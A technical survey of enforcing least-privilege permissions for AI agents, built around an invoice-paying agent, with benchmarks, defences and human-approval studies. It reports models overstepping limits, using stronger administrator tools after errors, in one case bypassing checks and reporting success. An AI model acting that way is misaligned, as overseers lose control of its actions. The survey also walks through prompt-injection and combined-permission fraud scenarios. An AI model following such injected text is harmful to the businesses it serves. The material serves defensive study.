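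Inferred policies typically fail on rare but legitimate work. Half of the requests that AgentGuardian wrongly refused had unusually long inputs or running times, and the rest departed from the workflows in the logs. If one invoice in a hundred is a credit note, a sample of 60 invoices has a 55% chance of including none, and a policy learned from that sample may well refuse the first credit note that arrives.

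Too few records can also produce rules that are too loose. With only ten samples, AgentGuardian wrote patterns that accepted any text. *VEPA* (2026) notes that this was already a central concern in older research on learning access rules from sparse logs. An example rule in Abaev and colleagues' own paper is also too loose. They present it as confining an agent to text files in two folders, but as printed, its last alternative accepts any text file whose path contains no spaces.

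Another weakness of logs is that they show what the agent used, which may be more than it needed. More data won't fix this. If the invoice agent had a clerk's role during the trial and routinely exported the whole ledger to look up one order, a policy inferred from the logs would allow the export.

The third method is to have a model generate the policy from a description of the task. Models make mistakes even when given the policy in plain English. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) describes a test in which a model translated such policies into Rego, a language for access rules. The model failed to write a working prohibition for 62.5% of the policies meant to forbid something, and it dropped the ownership condition from 60% of the policies that had one. It also tended to replace a specific person with a role, so that a rule about "the assigned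 nurse" applied to every nurse. The rules were valid Rego, so a syntax check wouldn't have caught these errors.

A task description gives the model less information, because the user states a goal but not the permissions it requires. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* tests this with 120 tasks in which a model reads an instruction, looks at the computer's files and decides which of them the agent may read, change or run. Tu and Tu (2026) report in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* that leading models withheld access the task required and also granted access it didn't.

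Sharma and colleagues' PAuth treats a request as permission for only the specific operations it implies. It needs no further detail for a request like "Pay Bob $100", but it asks the user when a request is too vague to settle details such as the amount or recipient. "Clear the backlog" could therefore lead to a question for every invoice. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes a test set for PAuth with 100 tasks and 634 improper calls, which change the amount or recipient, use a tool the task didn't call for, or skip a condition the user set.

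The invoices contain the missing details, but if a policy generator read them, a fraudster could use an invoice to influence the policy. Zhou and Zhang describe Conseca, a system that derives policies only from context that someone has designated as trusted. The narrow grant follows the same principle by taking the payment limit from the purchase order, which the company wrote.

An expert-written grant, tested against past invoices, is probably the best choice for the invoice agent because its job changes little. Generated policies make more sense for general assistants, provided an expert has set an outer limit that the policies can't exceed.

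### When a model picks the stronger tool

An administrator might leave an agent a few extra tools, assuming it won't use them without a reason. Yang, Bu and colleagues tested that assumption in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (June 2026), using 11 models and 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones, and any of the six could complete the task alone. Two AI models and then human reviewers checked that this was true.

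Each modest tool returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, on first use and worked on the second. The stronger tools worked immediately. A model had five turns, and the researchers counted a failure if it used a stronger tool while a modest one remained untried. In one case, a user asked the model to enrol a student in a biology course. The ordinary enrolment tool was briefly unavailable, so the model used an administrator's tool that bypassed the checks, and reported success.

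Six of the 11 models failed in more than 30% of tasks. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, failed most often, at 64.9% and 55.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 each failed in less than 10%.

Most of the better models' failures came after errors. GPT-5.2 turned to a stronger tool first only five times, compared with 13 times after trying one modest tool and 35 times after trying two. Every modest tool in the test failed once, so the headline rates describe how agents behave when tools fail. When everything works, GPT-5.2's rate would be closer to 1%. But tools do fail in practice. If the accounting system times out under the month-end load, an invoice agent that can also release payments may release one to try to finish the job.

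*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates among ten leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models went beyond the minimum set of tools between 44% and 61% of the time when given 1,543 requests involving email, online shopping and files. The broader tools in this test usually needed fewer arguments, which made them more convenient. The scoring was also stricter, since any tool outside the smallest sufficient set counted as excess, even a harmless one. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other, but a company can't assume that its own agent would match either rate.

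Telling the model to use the weakest sufficient tool helps a little. Yang and colleagues added such an instruction, along with advice to retry before moving to a stronger tool, and found that its effect faded once tools began to fail. Tu and Tu ran the same benchmark on another small model, Qwen3.5-4B, where a similar instruction reduced failures from 45.2% to 41.2%.

General safety training doesn't reliably help. After Yang and colleagues applied one such method to Qwen2.5-7B, the model refused 85.8% of harmful requests, up from 21.6%, but its use of unnecessarily strong tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The training taught the model to refuse harmful requests, and the requests in the tool test were all harmless, which may partly explain the result.

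Training aimed at the problem works better. Yang and colleagues showed models examples of careful tool choice, then rewarded them for finishing tasks with low-privilege tools. Qwen3-8B's failure rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and a smaller reasoning model reached 18.9%. Scores on general tests changed little.

It is less clear how far the lesson carries over to new situations. Tu and Tu trained Qwen3.5-4B on 1,500 of their own tasks, and its rate of excessive actions on similar tasks fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. On Yang and colleagues' benchmark, the rate barely changed, from 45.2% to 45.0%. It fell to 38.1% only after training on 400 further tasks, half of them modelled on that benchmark, and to 26.7% with the instruction added. Tu and Tu recommend training as a supplement to outside controls. The company can prevent improper releases by the invoice agent by not giving it the release tool.

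### Harmless permissions that combine

The narrow grant has a gap that a review of the invoice agent alone wouldn't reveal. Suppose the company also runs a supplier-records agent, which reads emails from suppliers and updates their addresses and bank details. This agent has no access to payments, and the invoice agent can't change bank details, but a fraudster could use the two together.

1. The fraudster poses as a genuine supplier and emails new bank details to the records agent.
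2. The records agent updates the supplier's record, as its permissions allow.
3. The real supplier sends its next invoice.
4. The invoice agent finds the matching order and drafts a payment to the account on file, which now belongs to the fraudster.
5. The person in finance sees a real invoice, a matching order and the account on file, and releases the payment.

The supplier's record connected the two agents, because one could change it and the invoice agent's payments depended on it. The agents never exchanged a message, and nobody hijacked the invoice agent, which handled a genuine invoice correctly.

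*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formally proves that two agents can together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone. The smallest case needs only three capabilities, two of which jointly produce the third. For example, if one agent can change the account on file and another can draft a payment to that account, together they can pay a fraudster. The mathematics is deliberately simple, but it shows that checking each agent separately, however carefully, is not enough to make the whole system safe.

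Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) estimates that with *n* skills (reusable packages of instructions for agents), the number of possible *k*-step chains can grow as fast as *n* to the power *k*. Twenty skills could form up to 8,000 three-step chains.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to decide which combinations deserve attention. Two agents "meet" if one can write to something the other reads, or if they can communicate directly. Parisel then measures how far apart their permissions lie in the company's hierarchy. For two different resources, the distance is

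*distance* = *F* × 2<sup>−(2*D* + 1)</sup>

where *D* is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources and *F* runs from 1 to 2 with their sensitivity. If the greatest distance between the relevant permissions reaches a threshold the company has chosen, the pair becomes a link in a graph. The company then searches the graph for dangerous patterns, such as an agent that can influence another agent whose access it approves.

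In Parisel's worked example, a link between finance and engineering has *D* = 1 and *F* = 1.75, which gives a distance of about 0.22, and he uses that value as the threshold. The method would then miss the bank-details fraud, because if everything both agents touch belongs to finance, *D* is at least 2 and the distance can't exceed 0.0625. Lowering the threshold would catch the pair but also produce many more links to review. The method seems best at finding unexpected connections between distant departments, whereas the permissions needed for payment fraud tend to be close together.

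Information can combine in the same way as actions. Surapani and colleagues note that an assistant with access to someone's calendar, location, email and contacts may work out relationships that no single source discloses. They list limiting this accumulation among the main unsolved problems in agent authorization.

Two recent experiments suggest that it helps to check the combined result as well as the separate permissions. In *Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), agents made contributions that were individually acceptable but together enabled a prohibited use. Reviewing the combined product cut the rate at which prohibited results went through from 86% to zero, without blocking permitted ones. *ChainCaps* (2026) addresses chains of actions such as reading a confidential document, summarising it and sending the summary outside. Its software attaches restrictions to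 each piece of data and applies them to anything an agent makes from it. Across five models, attack success rates fell from 25–68% to at most 4.8%.

A simpler remedy would probably be enough for the two finance agents. Someone should confirm every change of bank details by phoning the supplier on a number the company already had, and the screen for releasing a payment should show when those details last changed.

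## Enforcing permissions on every tool call

A policy has no effect until software checks each tool call against it. In the earlier overpayment, a supplier billed £4,900 and the invoice agent drafted a payment of £9,400. Suppose the purchase order has £4,900 left to pay and the company has adopted the narrow grant, which caps each draft at the order's unpaid balance. The call would then take this path.

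1. The model produces text that names the draft-payment tool and gives an order number, an amount and an invoice number.
2. The harness recognises this as a tool call but doesn't run it yet. It sends the call to the policy decision point, along with the agent's identity, the run number and the name of Amina Yusuf, the clerk who asked for the work.
3. The policy decision point finds the rule for draft payments and gets the order's current balance from the accounting system. It can't rely on the agent's figure, which may come from the invoice.
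4. It finds that £9,400 exceeds £4,900 and answers "deny", with a reason.
5. The harness logs the denial and gives the model the reason in place of a result. After an "allow", it would have attached the agent's credential and forwarded the call to the accounting system.

Most of the parts are easy to obtain. Pi, the open-source toolkit that *Authority Is Not a String* builds on, lets an extension abort any tool call before it runs and send the model a reason. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* recommends authorizing every call against a written policy before execution. But *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks and found that by default they restrict which tools an agent can use but don't authorize each call. With those defaults, the invoice agent would have the right three tools without the limits on accounts and amounts.

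### Why the check sits outside the model

If the company instead wrote the limits into the agent's instructions and relied on the model to follow them, a model that had just read a fraudster's invoice would decide whether to pay the fraudster. Shi, He and colleagues point out in *Progent* (2025) that a model may make different decisions across runs even without an attacker. A check that compares two numbers gives the same answer every time, and nothing written on the invoice can change it.

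Some of the systems below use a second language model in the outside check, either to write the policy or to judge risky calls. Their security depends largely on whether an attacker's text can reach that model.

A denial can end the run, pause it for a person or return a message to the model. By default, Shi and colleagues return a message that gives the reason, suggests trying other tools or arguments, and repeats the user's task, so that a hijacked agent can drop the attacker's request and finish the real work. The invoice agent would probably reread the invoice and try again with £4,900. It might also try two drafts of £4,700, but the second would fail because the narrow grant subtracts waiting drafts from the balance.

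Returning a message when a call is denied carries some risk. Yang and colleagues found that models often turn to a stronger tool after a temporary error, and they may do the same after a denial. A hijacked agent can also learn the exact limit from a detailed reason. The company might therefore return a message when an amount is wrong but end the run when the agent asks for a tool its job never requires.

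### The AgentDojo benchmark

Researchers often test these systems on AgentDojo, a public benchmark from 2024. It has 97 harmless tasks in simulated banking, Slack messaging, travel booking and office work, and 629 variants in which the data an agent reads contains an injected instruction. The attack success rate is the share of those variants in which the agent carries out the attacker's task. Utility is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes, with or without an attack.

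The scores don't include delay or the number of questions a person has to answer. The test tasks are also short. In a set of 100 that *Beyond OAuth* adapted mostly from AgentDojo, 56 needed fewer than three tool calls, whereas an invoice agent may make thousands in a month.

Scoring can differ between papers too. AgentDojo counts one Slack attack as successful if the forbidden call appears in the record, even if the defence blocked it. Shi and colleagues corrected those results by hand and excluded two travel attacks that persuade the agent to book a different but legitimate hotel. They argued that an attacker who controls the hotel information could falsify it, and that even a person couldn't tell. That is a fair reason to leave the attacks out of a permissions test, but a company that pays invoices faces the same kind of deception.

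### Rules that can't loosen silently

Shi and colleagues tested a system called Progent this way. Its policies consist of rules about tools and their arguments, such as "allow a draft payment when the order is 1182 and the amount is at most £4,900". Progent checks prohibitions first, then permissions, and blocks any call that matches neither.

A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything from outside. The policy may need to change as the agent learns more, so after each tool call the model decides, without seeing the result, whether an update might be necessary. If so, it reads the result and proposes a new policy.

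An attacker's text could influence that proposal, so Progent compares the old and new policies with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, Progent applies the new policy *P′* automatically only when

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

The new policy must not allow any call that the old one blocked. Lowering the £4,900 limit would pass this check, but adding the release tool would need approval, even if a prompt injection had caused the model to propose it.

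With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another injection benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Utility stayed close to the undefended agent's on both.

The researchers approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user, so these figures are weak evidence about the solver. The reduction therefore came from the rules the model wrote. The initial policy, with no updates, brought the AgentDojo rate down to 2.5%. Rejecting every expansion did slightly better than approving them all, and a careful human reviewer brought the rate to zero. Attacks aimed at the policy-writing model itself raised the rate only a little.

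The 39.9% starting point is also high by current standards. Progent reduced Claude Sonnet 4's rate from 6.8% to 0.5%, which is probably a better guide to the benefit for a recent model.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that its updates may loosen limits when a tool returns hostile text. Progent's current version addresses the objection about updates, provided the approver is careful. The objection about correctness still applies, because the solver can show that a new policy is no wider than the old one but not that the old one was right. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Hand-written rules stopped them all, but the people who wrote the rules knew which tools to trust.

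Progent also has to intercept the calls. One version runs as a proxy between the agent and its tools, which requires no changes to the agent but misses the agent's built-in tools. Another version covers built-in tools too, but requires a few lines of code.

### Choosing the narrowest OAuth scopes

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) bases its policy on the scopes that services already define for OAuth, such as permission to read a calendar, instead of having a model write one. It treats a scope that covers more tools as broader and more sensitive. When the agent submits its plan, MiniScope selects the least permissive set of scopes that covers it, using integer linear programming, a method for finding the best combination of yes-or-no choices. The user approves any new scopes. MiniScope then checks every call against the granted scopes and keeps the user's credentials away from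 the agent.

The researchers tested MiniScope with model-generated requests for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. When language models chose the scopes instead, proprietary models picked the minimum set 70–83% of the time and open models 20–34%. MiniScope also found six existing connectors with more access than they needed.

Zhu and colleagues measured the size of the permissions, the delay and the effort for users, but not how often attacks succeeded. Their design doesn't stop misuse within a granted scope, such as a draft for £9,400. The plan comes from an agent that may already be hijacked, so the user is the only barrier to a malicious request for more access.

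A task may also have more than one smallest set of permissions, as with the invoice that had no order number. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope uses a cost model to settle any remaining choice, and that it doesn't discuss whether the best answer is unique.

### Hiding dangerous tools until they are needed

AgenTRIM and risk-aware causal gating both limit which tools the agent has available at each step. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) first builds an inventory of the agent's tools. It searches the agent's code for tools, then prompts the agent to use each one to check that it exists. Across 500 test configurations, this process listed no nonexistent tools and missed 0.3% of the real ones. AgenTRIM then labels tools as low-risk if they only read data and high-risk if they make lasting changes.

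During a run, an agent that proposes only low-risk calls gets access to all the low-risk tools. If it proposes only high-risk calls, it gets access to just the tools it named. If it proposes both, it gets access to only the low-risk tools, and the high-risk calls must wait. A separate model then judges each high-risk call from a short summary of the task's progress, without seeing the agent's reasoning.

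By these rules, a hijacked agent that proposes only a payment would get the payment tool, so stopping the payment depends on the judge. An attacker may also be able to influence the judge, because its summary draws partly on earlier tools' output. Still, Betser and colleagues report that AgenTRIM substantially reduced attack success on AgentDojo while keeping task performance high. It also lost less utility under attack than the leading defences they compared it with, although they took those defences' results from the original papers.

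Risk-aware causal gating replaces the judge with recorded facts. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, describe each tool by the facts it needs and the facts it produces. At each step, their software looks for the best sequence of tools from the current facts to the goal, and shows the model only what comes next. It scores each sequence as

*score* = *cost* + *λ* × *risk*

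where *cost* is the number of steps and *risk* adds 0 for each low-risk tool, 1 for each medium-risk tool and 4 for each high-risk tool. The software chooses the lowest score, so a larger *λ* makes it accept a longer route to avoid a dangerous tool.

A risky tool also stays hidden from the agent until a trusted step has established a particular fact. For the invoice agent, the draft-payment tool could stay hidden until the accounting system confirms an open order. The text of an invoice must never be able to mark that order as confirmed.

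Iyer and Babu tested the method on their own benchmark of 100 tools, 182 tasks and 240 attacks. They used a scripted agent that obeys every injected instruction if the necessary tool is visible.

| Tools the agent can see | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 100% | 100% |
| The ten that best match the request's keywords | 100% | 100% |
| Those that could run at this point | 75% | 100% |
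| The next ones on the route to the goal | 25% | 100% |
| The next ones, with gating (*λ* = 2) | 0% | 100% |

Seven real models produced the same 25% and 0% under the last two arrangements. The zero follows almost by definition, because an agent can't call a tool that the harness doesn't offer. The 25% reflects the test's design, since a quarter of the tasks used for the attacks contained a dangerous shortcut. Gating didn't prevent any tasks from being finished, which is more informative, though the researchers wrote both the tasks and the tool descriptions. They call the lack of an independent test, such as AgentDojo, the most important gap in their evidence.

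The protection also ends once a tool becomes visible. In the benchmark, reading an email can establish that its recipient is confirmed, which unlocks the tool for sending mail, but gating doesn't then check the address the agent uses. When the researchers let injected text forge the authorizing fact, attack success returned to 25%.

### Checking a call against the user's request

PAuth derives permission from the user's request, and the service that receives a call checks the address and the amount as well. *Beyond OAuth* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi credit card balance from their Chase account if the balance is over $1,000.

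1. The user signs the text of the request, and each bank receives a copy that the agent can't alter.
2. A language model at Chase translates the request into a short program. Ordinary software extracts the part that determines the Chase payment, which the researchers call a slice.
3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed "envelope", which also records the request that produced the number.
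4. The agent asks Chase to pay. Chase verifies Citi's signature, confirms that $1,200 is over $1,000 and calculates a quarter.
5. Chase pays if the amount is $300 and the recipient is Citi. If the agent asks for $301, or names another recipient, Chase asks the user.

The model at Chase receives the signed request and the tool descriptions but no emails or web pages, so an injected instruction cannot reach it. If it translates the request into the wrong rule, the usual result is an unnecessary question, because that rule is unlikely to match an attacker's exact account and amount.

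All 634 improper calls in the test led to a question to the user. Ordinary OAuth would have allowed every call that used the right tool with a false amount or recipient. But the paper counts each question as a block, and the researchers didn't test whether people answer correctly. They also wrote the improper calls themselves instead of hijacking a model, so the result isn't comparable with an attack success rate on AgentDojo.

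The effect on useful work depended on how complete the requests were. Only 71 of the 100 tasks ran without a question as originally written, but all 100 did after the researchers added the missing details. One original request, for example, asked the agent to update a rent payment without stating the new rent. If Amina had to type in the amount from every invoice, she would be doing much of the agent's job. She could instead ask it to pay the unpaid balance on order 1182, which the accounting system can look up and sign. That would work for an invoice that covers the whole order but not for one that covers half of it.

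PAuth also requires each service to receive the full text of the user's request and to either run a language model or rely on a trusted proxy that does.

### Showing the agent what access costs

The systems described so far restrict an agent but give it no reason to choose the less powerful of two permitted tools. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes a budget that extra access uses up and that refills over time. The agent starts with a small baseline of access and can temporarily obtain more, within a limit set by its owner. It can see how much budget the extra access uses, and can stop using budget by giving that access back. Software outside the agent sets these amounts and withdraws all extra access when the budget runs out.

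The cost per minute is

*cost* = *s* × Σ(*h* × *w*)

summed over everything the agent holds beyond its baseline. The weight *w* could be 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises with repeated requests. The multiplier *s* increases as the session approaches a forbidden combination, such as untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to change or send things. It is 1.5 when the session has one of these three properties and 3 when it has two. The software refuses the last one whatever the budget.

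In the worked example, a coding assistant has read public issues, which count as untrusted input, and needs to fix a build. Reading the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Write access adds a second property, so reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. An assistant that reads first, takes write access for six minutes and then returns it uses 93 units. Requesting both for 20 minutes would use 240 units.

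The example also includes an attack, in which a public issue contains instructions for the assistant to collect private code and publish it. The assistant obtains read access to eight private repositories before the budget stops it, but the ban on the forbidden combination prevents publication. The budget only limits how much access a hijacked agent can hold, and for how long.

Parkinson and colleagues chose these numbers to illustrate the idea and report no experimental results. They suggest comparing four conditions on AgentDojo and on Yang and colleagues' benchmark: no price, an instruction to prefer lower privilege, visible prices, and visible prices with an enforced budget. Models may ignore the prices, since they have no inherent reason to save their budget, or they may avoid access they need. The prices could also show a hijacked agent which resources are sensitive.

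Elastic privilege seems better suited to general assistants than to the invoice agent, whose access hardly changes. The invoice agent's ordinary work would also involve the forbidden combination, because it reads strangers' emails, sees confidential orders and creates drafts. The company would have to approve an exception each time, or pass a cleaned-up version of each invoice to a separate session.

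### A forged invoice that passes every rule

Suppose a supplier has an open order for £6,000 of shelving but has delivered nothing. It emails a forged delivery note and an invoice for the full amount. The order number, prices and bank account are all correct, and the email contains no instruction to the agent.

| System | What it would check | Why the payment would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | The tool and its arguments | The order is open and £6,000 is within its balance |
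| MiniScope | The agent's scopes | The agent may create drafts |
| AgenTRIM | Whether the call fits the task so far | The agent has matched the invoice to an order, so a draft is the natural next step |
| Causal gating | Whether a trusted step has unlocked the tool | The accounting system has confirmed the order |
| PAuth | Whether the payment follows from the request and signed records | Amina asked to pay the balance, and the records show £6,000 |

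The agent has done its job correctly using false information. Each system compares the call with a permission, a request or a record, but none of these shows whether the shelves arrived. A warehouse receipt would, but a consultant's invoice may have no such record, and only the manager who ordered the work knows whether it was done.

The researchers acknowledge this limit. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the privileges a task needs, and Iyer and Babu exclude misuse of a tool after legitimate authorization. A low attack success rate on AgentDojo is therefore evidence that an agent will refuse a stranger's instruction to send money, but it does not show that the agent will pay only genuine invoices.

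### Measuring whether enforcement works

A company needs at least four measures to judge its own enforcement.

| Measure | A test for the invoice agent | A common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks stopped | Plant hostile invoices and count harmful drafts, with and without the check | Counting a question to a person as a stopped attack |
| Legitimate actions denied | Replay last month's correct payments and count refusals | Looking only at overall task success |
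| Delay | Time each invoice with and without the check | Reporting only the average |
| User burden | Count questions per 100 invoices and the minutes spent answering | Counting questions per policy change instead of per task |

A high overall success rate can hide failures on tasks that need risky tools. When Iyer and Babu set *λ* to 0.5, 89% of all tasks succeeded under gating, but half of the tasks that needed a risky tool failed because gating never made the tool available. If most of the invoice agent's work is reading, a similar average could hide a check that refuses many of its payments.

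Delay varies widely between designs. MiniScope added 1–7% to the running time. AgenTRIM took about 1.85 times as long as the unprotected agent, presumably because it calls extra models during the run. PAuth's main cost is the initial translation, which averaged between $0.002 and $0.038 per task, depending on the model. These delays would be tolerable for invoices due in 30 days, but perhaps not for a customer waiting in a chat window.

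The figures for user burden are harder to compare. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope's confirmation rate ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user. Only 6% of Progent's policy updates needed approval, but one task can involve several updates, so the share of tasks that need approval could be higher. PAuth prompted the user on 29 of the 100 original requests. At that rate, if the invoice agent handled 1,000 invoices a month, someone would have to answer 290 prompts a month, and each careless answer could let an attack through.

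## Temporary access and human approval

The invoice agent's narrow grant leaves out suppliers' bank details, because the accounting system normally fills in the account on file. But suppose one supplier, Hartwell Tools, has two accounts on file, one in pounds and one in euros. The agent must tell the draft-payment tool which account to use, but it can't see either one to compare it with the account number on the invoice.

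The company can refuse, grant access that expires, or ask a person. The last two often go together, since a person can approve access that lasts only minutes. Adding bank details to the agent's permanent permissions would be easier but would expose them to every later run.

### Choosing by impact and reversibility

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but leave most thresholds to the organisation. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) gives a useful order for the checks: first block whatever a rule forbids, then allow whatever a rule marks as low-risk, and send the rest to a person.

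For the invoice agent, the first step would block actions the job never requires, such as deleting ledger entries or changing the agent's own permissions. The company could sort other requests like this.

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Low impact | Grant automatically, with an expiry (correct the agent's own waiting draft) | Ask one person (read one supplier's bank details) |
| High impact | Ask one person (put all of a supplier's payments on hold) | Ask two people, or leave the action to staff (change a supplier's bank details) |

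If the agent often gets an action wrong, the company should treat that action as higher impact. Finer categories would fit the work better, but somebody has to maintain them.

### One payment that needs bank details

Reading Hartwell's accounts is low-impact because the agent has no tool for sending the details out, but it is hard to undo because nobody can take back a disclosure. Parkinson and colleagues point out that a short expiry offers little protection because a disclosure can happen in seconds. They recommend approval for each use where misuse would be irreversible.

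They also suggest building the explanation from trusted facts instead of the agent's own account, which a hidden instruction may control. The harness could therefore assemble this request.

| Item | What the approver sees | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | invoice-agent, run 9127, for Amina Yusuf | The agent's token |
| Action | Read the two accounts on file for Hartwell Tools | The tool call |
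| Reason | Order 1347 has £2,150 unpaid, and the supplier has two accounts | The accounting system |
| Consequence | The agent can choose either account for one draft, which a person must still release | The company's policy |
| Limits | One read, within ten minutes, in this run only | The company's policy |

The request then goes through these steps.

1. The policy decision point finds that the call needs approval, and the harness pauses the run.
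2. The harness sends the request to Joan Okafor, who maintains supplier records. Amina asked for the work, so somebody else should approve the extra access.
3. Joan approves, and the authorization server issues a token for that one read. Ordinary OAuth scopes may be too broad for this. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an extension that allows more detailed grants.
4. The harness reads the accounts, passes them to the model and discards the token. An unused token would expire after ten minutes.
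5. The agent finds the account that matches the invoice and drafts the payment.

| Time | Log entry |
|---|---|
| 10:02:14 | Run 9127 requested access 311: read accounts of Hartwell Tools, for order 1347 |
| 10:06:40 | j.okafor approved access 311: one read, expires 10:16:40 |
| 10:06:42 | Run 9127 read accounts of Hartwell Tools under access 311 |
| 10:06:42 | Access 311 ended: used |
| 10:07:05 | Run 9127 created draft 5602, £2,150, to account ending 4417 |

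The permission expires, but the account numbers stay in the model's context. Parkinson and colleagues therefore count a session as holding sensitive data until the system discards its context. The company should end run 9127 after this draft and start a new run for the next invoice.

Commercial agents often offer looser choices. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, users of its coding agent can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. In this case, a session-long approval could open every supplier's accounts. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June. They found no way within the app of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to withdraw access to a folder once a user had granted it, and old sessions still had that access when reopened.

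If the agent makes the same request every week, Parkinson and colleagues would have the owner review its permanent permissions. They caution that frequent use shows that the agent needs the access, but not that permanent access is safe. A better fix here would be a tool that takes the account number on the invoice and reports which account on file it matches, if any. The agent would then never need to see the bank details.

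### What the 93% figure shows

All of this depends on Joan reading the request. NIST compares careless approval of agents' requests with "MFA bombing", in which an attacker sends a user repeated login prompts until the user blindly approves one. People can fall into the same habit when an agent asks too often, because clicking "allow" lets the work continue. The log would still show an approval, but that would be poor evidence that anyone had considered the request.

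Users of Claude Code approved 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Parkinson and colleagues, among others, cite this figure. Anthropic doesn't give the number of users or prompts, the period, or the share of prompts that were risky. If seven prompts in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would also approve 93%, so the figure doesn't show whether users approve too many.

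Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the approval rate for permission prompts at 97% and reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

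The low overall rate may exaggerate the problem, because the testers weren't working on their own code and so had less to lose than a real user, and because Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval. The decline is harder to dismiss, since the stakes were equally low throughout, although people who saw 50 prompts may have differed from those who saw fewer.

Some users stop the approval prompts altogether. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 5% of active command-line users had allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules with nearly the same effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval of everything. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, it showed a command but not how it would affect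 the user's files.

### Fewer and clearer prompts

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better approval screen helps. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. A hidden instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor, and the tool, recipient and file name all look fine.

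Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions using one of four screens. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact tool arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
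| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The consequence summary, which in this scenario says that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, may have helped further. Compared with the full log, the adjusted reduction was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so it includes no difference. Real reviewers see far fewer attacks than these volunteers did, so they would probably be less alert.

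Better approval screens also take longer to review. At the 290 prompts a month estimated earlier for a PAuth-style check, reviewers would spend about an hour and 20 minutes a month with the short description, or about two hours and 40 minutes with the consequence summary. A finance team could manage that, but it is a good reason to cut the number of prompts first.

But fewer prompts don't guarantee more careful answers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group had to approve or block each action. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the second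 group's rate of blocking excessive actions was 20.1 percentage points lower.

The rules group had chosen "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, but then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions it was asked about, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action individually. Yan recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment, and many of the excesses were mild, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Still, the result gives reason not to assume that people who see fewer prompts will scrutinise each one more closely.

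### Approving a plan in advance

NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as a way to reduce consent fatigue. For the invoice agent, Amina might approve a plan to process the 40 invoices now in the mailbox, drafting payments only to accounts on file and for no more than £60,000 in total. The harness would treat anything outside the plan as a new request. Without that enforcement, the plan would describe the agent's expected actions but not limit them.

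Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, which is the best evidence that people read the plans. Users presumably reject some plans for poor engineering rather than danger, so the 39% figure doesn't measure how many harmful plans they catch.

A single approval can also come before the end of a task. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 participants finished tasks 13.54% faster when they could confirm the agent's work at intermediate points, and 81% preferred this. The experiment was about efficiency, but the invoice agent could also stop for confirmation after matching the invoices and before drafting any payments.

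### Approving low-risk actions automatically

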